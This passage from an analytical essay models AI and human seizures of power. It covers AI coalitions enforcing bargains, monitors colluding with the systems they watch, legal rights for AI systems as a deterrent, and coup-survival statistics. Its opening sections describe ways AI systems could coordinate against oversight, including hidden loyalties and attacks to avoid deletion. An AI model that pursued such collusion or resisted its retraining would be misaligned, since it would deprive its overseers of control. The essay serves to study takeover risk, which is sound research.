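Human plotters also struggle to hold each other to their bargains, because no court will enforce them. AI systems might have better ways to enforce theirs. Carlsmith notes that some might not need to bargain, since copies of one model could all have the same long-term goal. But he adds that each copy could instead want power for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would.

AI systems with different goals could try to secure an agreement in ways that human conspirators can't. One system could give its partners a complete copy of itself, which they could test in thousands of simulations where it had a chance to betray them. The partners could also train a new system to pursue an agreed mixture of their goals and put it in charge of everything they won. That agreement would enforce itself, because the new system would be built to carry it out.

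Both methods have weaknesses. A copy that recognised the simulations as tests might behave well only in them. Its owner would also take a risk, because partners holding the copy could study it for flaws or retrain it to serve them. A jointly trained successor would keep the bargain only if the training worked, and one partner might have given it a hidden loyalty. AI systems that couldn't solve these problems would be in much the same position as human plotters. Barnett thinks their ability to coordinate will improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond.

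People can make such bargains harder to strike. Carlsmith points out that a plot may need help from a system that another company trained by different methods, and that system is less likely to have gone wrong in the same way. Developers also use some AI systems to monitor others. But a monitor could knowingly approve dangerous behaviour, and the two systems might not need to exchange messages to cooperate if each could predict what the other would do.

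Plotters also have to worry about informers. An AI system that learned of a plot could report it in return for a reward, and a plot among ten systems would give people ten chances to find one willing to talk. At present, though, people have little to offer an informer, because it can't own property and nothing stops the company that owns it from taking back the reward or deleting the informer afterward.

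If a coalition of AI systems won and then broke up, people wouldn't necessarily get their power back. New autocracies often replace fallen ones, and some of the coalition's members would be the most likely to take over. A war between those members could also be worse for people than rule by either side.

### Legal rights as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems more to lose by granting them legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. They don't propose giving AI systems the vote, and their argument doesn't depend on whether these systems are conscious.

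Salib and Goldstein start by modeling conflict between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, with invented payoffs. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. They think present law creates this dilemma, because a company may delete or retrain any AI system whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts would back the company.

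A treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it once either side had destroyed the other. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as exchanging computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each of these trades is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

Trade does not remove the temptation completely. Each side now wants to trade if the other will trade, but still wants to attack if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Suppose a side believes there is a chance *q* that the other is peaceful, and trade would bring it a total of *T*. It does better to trade only if

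*q* × *T* > *q* × 5,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000

The side has to be 99.9 percent sure of the other's intentions if trade is worth 5,001, but only about 17 percent sure if trade is worth 10,000. The scheme therefore becomes much safer as the expected gains from trade grow, and fails if they are only slightly larger than the gains from war.

The expected gains also depend on how long trade lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that an AI system might value later trades less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if there is a chance *r* after each trade that trading will end, the expected total is 3 / *r*, which is less than 5,000 whenever *r* is above 0.06 percent. For a system that trades once a day, an *r* of 0.06 percent is equivalent to about a 20 percent chance each year that its owner replaces it. Larger or more frequent trades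 would raise the expected total, and so would a right not to be deleted, which Salib and Goldstein's right to sue partly provides.

They also describe what a peaceful settlement would have to offer. If each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of all resources, each can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives them more than that. By the same reasoning, the system in the worked example would want at least 64 percent if it were certain of keeping power, but would settle for a little over 32 percent if it had a 50 percent chance of keeping it. The instability of seized power would therefore help people even if nobody ever seized it, because a system that expected it might lose power would accept a smaller share in a settlement.

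There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment they cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein mention that war as a possible case of a state attacking before its rival grew too strong. People might have the same reason to attack AI systems early.

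Peace through trade lasts only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI system might pay a person to maintain its servers, even if it could do that work better itself, because this would free its time for more valuable research. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If the land and energy that keep a worker alive would be worth more to the AI system than her work, it would gain by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail in that case.

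Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, since a system that can earn money can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would still let AI systems buy computing power, since that is much of what they would gain from trade. But they suggest banning investment in weapons and political influence, banning self-improvement without human oversight, and punishing violations severely. They argue that punishment can deter only a system with something to lose, which is a good reason to give it property. They also suggest preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, so that an AI system would gain less by attacking. They concede that none of this would restrain a system strong enough to win while losing almost nothing.

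That leaves systems strong enough to be a threat but too weak to be sure of winning, and it may be hard to tell when the first of them arrives. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant rights too early than too late. They think a mistake could be reversed, because they expect people to take the rights away quickly after any serious AI attack. An AI system could expect this too, and would then have less reason to count on its rights when deciding whether to keep the peace.

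## Putting instability into a takeover model

The worked example for AI systems used one invented number for the chance of keeping power. A threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, can replace that number with several narrower estimates. For a seizure of power, it helps to separate the seizure itself, the dependence period in which the new ruler still needs many people to cooperate, and the time after machines have replaced those people. The ruler could lose power at any stage, but for different reasons and at different rates.

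For a human usurper, the chance of getting through all three is

*s* × (1 − *r*)^*D* × (1 − *m*)^*T*

Here *s* is the chance that the seizure succeeds, *r* is the yearly breakdown rate during the *D* years of dependence, and *m* is the yearly breakdown rate during the *T* years after that.

According to Timoneda et al., about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, so *s* might be 0.5. For illustration, *r* might be 17 percent a year, and *m* might be 0.1 percent a year for a century. If the ruler needs people for two years, his chance of lasting is then 0.5 × 0.69 × 0.90, or about 31 percent. If he needs them for ten years, his chance is about 7 percent. A model that covered only the seizure would give 50 percent in both cases.

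The dependence period matters most for whether people will outlive the usurper, while lock-in depends more on *m*, the regime's yearly chance of falling once machines have replaced people. If *m* were 0.1 percent, the regime would have a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years. At 1 percent, the chance would be about one in 23,000. We can't estimate *m* from historical records because no ruler has reached that stage.

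### How long the ruler needs people

Figures for *r* vary widely. *Leadership transitions and survival* (Zhu 2025) puts the average tenure of coup leaders at 5.4 years, which implies a breakdown rate of about 17 percent a year if their risk is constant. For non-revolutionary autocratic regimes, the rate is 5.4 percent a year (the repeated 5.4 is a coincidence). The table shows what these and some other past rates would mean for dependence periods of different lengths.

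| Where the rate comes from | Breakdown rate per year | Chance of lasting 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup leaders, all departures | 17% | 69% | 40% | 16% |
| Coup leaders, forced removals only | 9% | 83% | 62% | 39% |
| Non-revolutionary autocratic regimes | 5.4% | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Leaders who overstayed their terms, forced removals only | 3.7% | 93% | 83% | 69% |
| Revolutionary regimes | 1.1% | 98% | 94% | 89% |

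The speed of automation matters as much as the choice of rate. A coup leader with a 17 percent rate who needs people for two years is as likely to stay in power for that time as a regime with a 5.4 percent rate that needs them for almost seven. Forecasters disagree about this speed even more than historians could disagree about the rate. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be able to do without people entirely within ten years, while Lee's median estimate was 50 years. A ruler could manage with less than full independence, but if he did need people for 50 years, he would have only a 57 percent chance of lasting that long, even at the revolutionary rate.

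The need for people would also fade gradually, as machines replaced clerks before they replaced electricians. If an annual rate of 17 percent fell steadily to zero over ten years, the ruler would have about a 40 percent chance of surviving, the same as if he faced the full rate for five years.

A government could also automate first and seize power afterwards. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of Forethought described a country where elections continue but a small group with the best AI makes the important decisions. Citizens have lost their jobs and vote for whichever candidate offers the best handouts. If the group later cancelled the elections, the record of coup leaders would be almost irrelevant. The group would have little or no dependence period left to survive, because it would have replaced the soldiers and officials while it was still a lawful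 government and few of them had a reason to rebel.

### Why past rates may mislead

The 17 percent rate includes every departure, even those of leaders who never meant to stay. Niger's officers, for example, seized power in 2010 and handed it to an elected president the next year. Rivals forced out only about half of the 141 coup leaders in Zhu's analysis. The others retired, died, handed over power or were still in office when the data ended. Counting only the forced removals gives the 9 percent in the table, which is probably a better estimate for a usurper who intends to stay.

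Automation could push the rate up or down. AI surveillance might make plots harder to organise, but generals who expected machines to replace them within two years would know that this was their last chance to act. Sudduth's work on purges suggests that officers are most dangerous when they expect to be weaker later. A usurper might therefore face the greatest danger shortly before he stopped needing people, and would have a strong reason to hide how close he was to that point.

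Uncertainty about a usurper's yearly risk of losing power also makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose a usurper is equally likely to resemble a typical coup leader, with a yearly risk of 17 percent, or a revolutionary regime, with a yearly risk of 1.1 percent. The average risk is 9 percent, which would give a 39 percent chance of lasting ten years. But the two ten-year chances are 16 and 89 percent, so the correct figure is their average, about 52 percent. If the usurper did last ten years, there would be an 85 percent chance that he resembled a revolutionary regime.

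These figures are at best loose analogies for an AI takeover. The people running the power stations might be as hard to coordinate under AI rulers as under human ones, but AI systems wouldn't have ageing leaders or ambitious colonels. A modeller would do better to try a wide range of rates than to pick one from the table.

### Why a short tyranny can still be a catastrophe

The Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh in April 1975 and began emptying the city the same day. They killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a quarter of Cambodia's population, through execution, forced labour and starvation before Vietnam's army drove them from power in January 1979. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* lists the regime among the "early deaths" of revolutionary governments. In the three-phase model, it would count as a takeover that failed during the dependence period.

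The Khmer Rouge depended heavily on their subjects' labour and still killed them on this scale. Dependence gives a ruler a reason to keep enough workers alive, but he may misjudge how many he needs or care more about something else.

A ruler who is losing power may also become more dangerous. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that leaders who are more likely to lose office are more likely to enter disputes with other countries. An elected leader hopes voters will rally round him, while a leader who fears a coup has to impress the people who could carry one out. Several studies that Geddes and colleagues cite also find that dictators who expect punishment after losing power start more wars. Personal dictators have good reason to expect punishment, since only 36 percent escaped exile, prison and death when democracy replaced their regime,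 and only 16 percent did when another autocracy replaced it. A usurper who has AI weapons might likewise use them if he has nowhere safe to go.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023) argue that leaders liberalise when a popular revolt is the greater danger and tighten their control when disloyal insiders are. They tested this by estimating each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup, and using those risks to predict changes in political institutions. If they are right, AI surveillance could remove one reason for concessions, because it would probably reduce the danger of a popular revolt before machines could replace the generals. A ruler who mainly feared his generals would then have little reason to give the public more freedom.

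Foreign pressure may shorten a usurper's rule while making it harsher. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, argue that hostile reactions at home and abroad shorten the rule of leaders installed by coups. They found tentative evidence that the reactions of other states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations mattered most afterwards. Thyne and Hitch, in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that coup leaders who face foreign condemnation tend to become more authoritarian to survive, while those with democratic backers have a reason to hold elections. Condemning a usurper may still be right, but people in the country could suffer for it before he falls.

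The fall of one usurper also does not necessarily end coercive rule. Vietnam installed a government in Cambodia that included Khmer Rouge defectors. One of them, Hun Sen, became prime minister in 1985, used force to remove a rival co-prime minister in 1997 and handed the office to his son in 2023.

A coup leader with a 17 percent chance of losing power each year has only about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten years. But fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies have led to democracy. If exactly a quarter of those changes led to democracy, and no democracy relapsed, the country would have roughly a 63 percent chance of spending the whole ten years under one coercive ruler or another. The chance might be lower for coups today, since more of them have led to elections since the Cold War. Still, whoever held power when the machines were ready would benefit from them, even if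 earlier usurpers had already been overthrown.

Even a failed seizure can leave power more concentrated. Timoneda et al. argue that a failed coup gives a dictator a chance to quickly take more power for himself. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a referendum the next year greatly expanded his powers. If a general's AI-enabled coup failed, the president who defeated it would have a reason the public would support for putting every military AI system under his personal control.

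### How published threat models treat lasting power

Some threat models put seizing and keeping power into a single step. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* multiplies six probabilities, starting with the probability that developers can build sufficiently capable AI by 2070. He gave a single 40 percent probability, conditional on the earlier steps, that AI systems' pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. That figure could mean a 40 percent chance of seizing power and near-certainty of keeping it, or an 80 percent chance of seizing it and a 50 percent chance of keeping it. Preparing people to resist after a takeover would help much only in the second case.

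Coup researchers often study only whether the seizure succeeds, which is reasonable for their purposes. Powell and Thyne's data set counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. A threat model that took its success rate from such data would not account for the chance of losing power after that.

Another kind of threat model starts from the powers that the American president and the Chinese Communist Party's general secretary already hold. They command the security services, and in an emergency their subordinates usually carry out orders of doubtful legality. Courts and elections take months or years, and a fast AI transition might be over by then. A leader with these powers could gain control in small, ambiguous steps that never gave any one official a clear reason to refuse. He could succeed without most people's active support as long as they were reluctant to resist.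 An AI system or a company executive seeking power might find it easier to manipulate or recruit him than to build a separate force. Once he had consolidated his rule, better AI could make it permanent.

This is a strong argument about how a seizure could happen, and history supports its view of the dependence period. Foreign conquerors have found it easier to rule through an existing state, as the Americans did in Japan. Rivals have removed leaders who overstayed their terms at a rate of only 3.7 percent a year, so such a leader has a 69 percent chance of getting through a ten-year dependence period. The claim of permanence needs more support. Stalin and Mao became too strong for any rival to displace, but Stalin's successors soon dismantled much of his terror, and Mao's reversed his economic policies. To rule permanently, a modern leader would have to solve succession and machine loyalty,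 and he would still have foreign rivals if he controlled only one country.

In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar argued, much as Caplan and Clare did, that a single world power might last because it would have no rivals. She added that if several powers remained, they might use AI systems to enforce a permanent agreement dividing up the world's resources, though she was unsure whether this would be technically possible. Such an agreement would also leave each ruler's internal problems unsolved.

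Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanence most carefully. Their October 2026 analysis separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people avoid permanent harm once it has happened. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control afterwards, then

chance of permanent harm = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + chance of permanent harm without a catastrophe

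The last term covers cases such as a gradual loss of control without any dramatic event. For every route to permanent harm, they ask for a separate explanation of why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover later. They also point out that failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove recovery is impossible. By that standard, a usurper's survival for thirty years would be evidence of durability but not of lock-in.

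Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safeguard by *Q* alone. For example, suppose that 100 possible futures include eight takeovers that people later reverse and two that are permanent, so *Q* is 80 percent. A safeguard that prevents six of the reversible takeovers and one of the permanent ones leaves two reversible and one permanent, so *Q* falls to 67 percent. The remaining takeovers are less likely to be reversed, but the safeguard has halved the number of permanent ones.

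Their framework doesn't estimate any of these probabilities or divide recovery into periods. The three-phase model could supply part of what is missing, since a ruler's chance of losing power during and after the dependence period helps determine *Q*. But *Q* would still be lower than that chance, because people can suffer permanent harm before a ruler falls, or another usurper can take over afterwards.

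### Whether instability deters usurpers

If seized power is unstable, people who know this might be less willing to seize it. Suppose a would-be usurper believes that his attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and that he then has a chance *h* of holding power until he no longer needs people. Call what he would gain by holding it *G*, and what he would lose by failing or falling later *L*. He does better to try only if

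*s* × *h* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If he fears prison or death as much as he wants permanent power, he needs more than a 50 percent chance of getting through both stages. With an 80 percent chance of seizing power and a 69 percent chance of keeping it, his overall chance is 55 percent, so he tries. If automation took ten years instead of two, and the yearly risk of losing power stayed the same, his chance of keeping power would drop to 16 percent and his overall chance to 13 percent, so he would not try. Slow automation could therefore prevent some coups and help defeat others.

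Someone who wanted power four times as much as he feared punishment would need only a 20 percent chance. A president who already expected to go to prison when he left office would have almost nothing left to lose, and might try at almost any odds. The inequality also leaves out the benefit a usurper would get from ruling for a few years before he fell, so it overstates how many people instability would deter.

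Overconfidence weakens deterrence further, because a usurper acts on the odds he believes in. If he thinks he has a 90 percent chance of success at each stage, he puts his chance of succeeding at both at 81 percent. The people who attempt coups are also likely to be those who overrate their chances, since others with the same ambitions but more accurate estimates stay out. An AI adviser that flattered its user would make this overconfidence worse, while an honest one might talk some plotters out of trying.

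Many plotters seem to go ahead despite poor odds. Researchers have counted nearly 500 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023. About half failed, and failed plotters often went to prison or died. These counts leave out officers who considered a coup and decided against it, so they don't prove that deterrence never works.

The expectation that usurpers fall could affect soldiers and officials more than it affects the usurper. They are more willing to disobey a ruler they expect to fall, and if enough of them disobey, he falls. The opposite belief could also be partly self-fulfilling, because officials who thought AI made any seizure of power permanent would have less reason to resist during the dependence period, when resistance could still work.

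A patient usurper could respond to the danger by waiting. If he believed the dependence period was the main threat to him, he would try to automate the army and the civil service before he broke the law, and he could present each step as an ordinary efficiency improvement. Fear of instability would then deter hasty plotters, whose rule was least likely to last anyway, but not the plotter who had prepared best.
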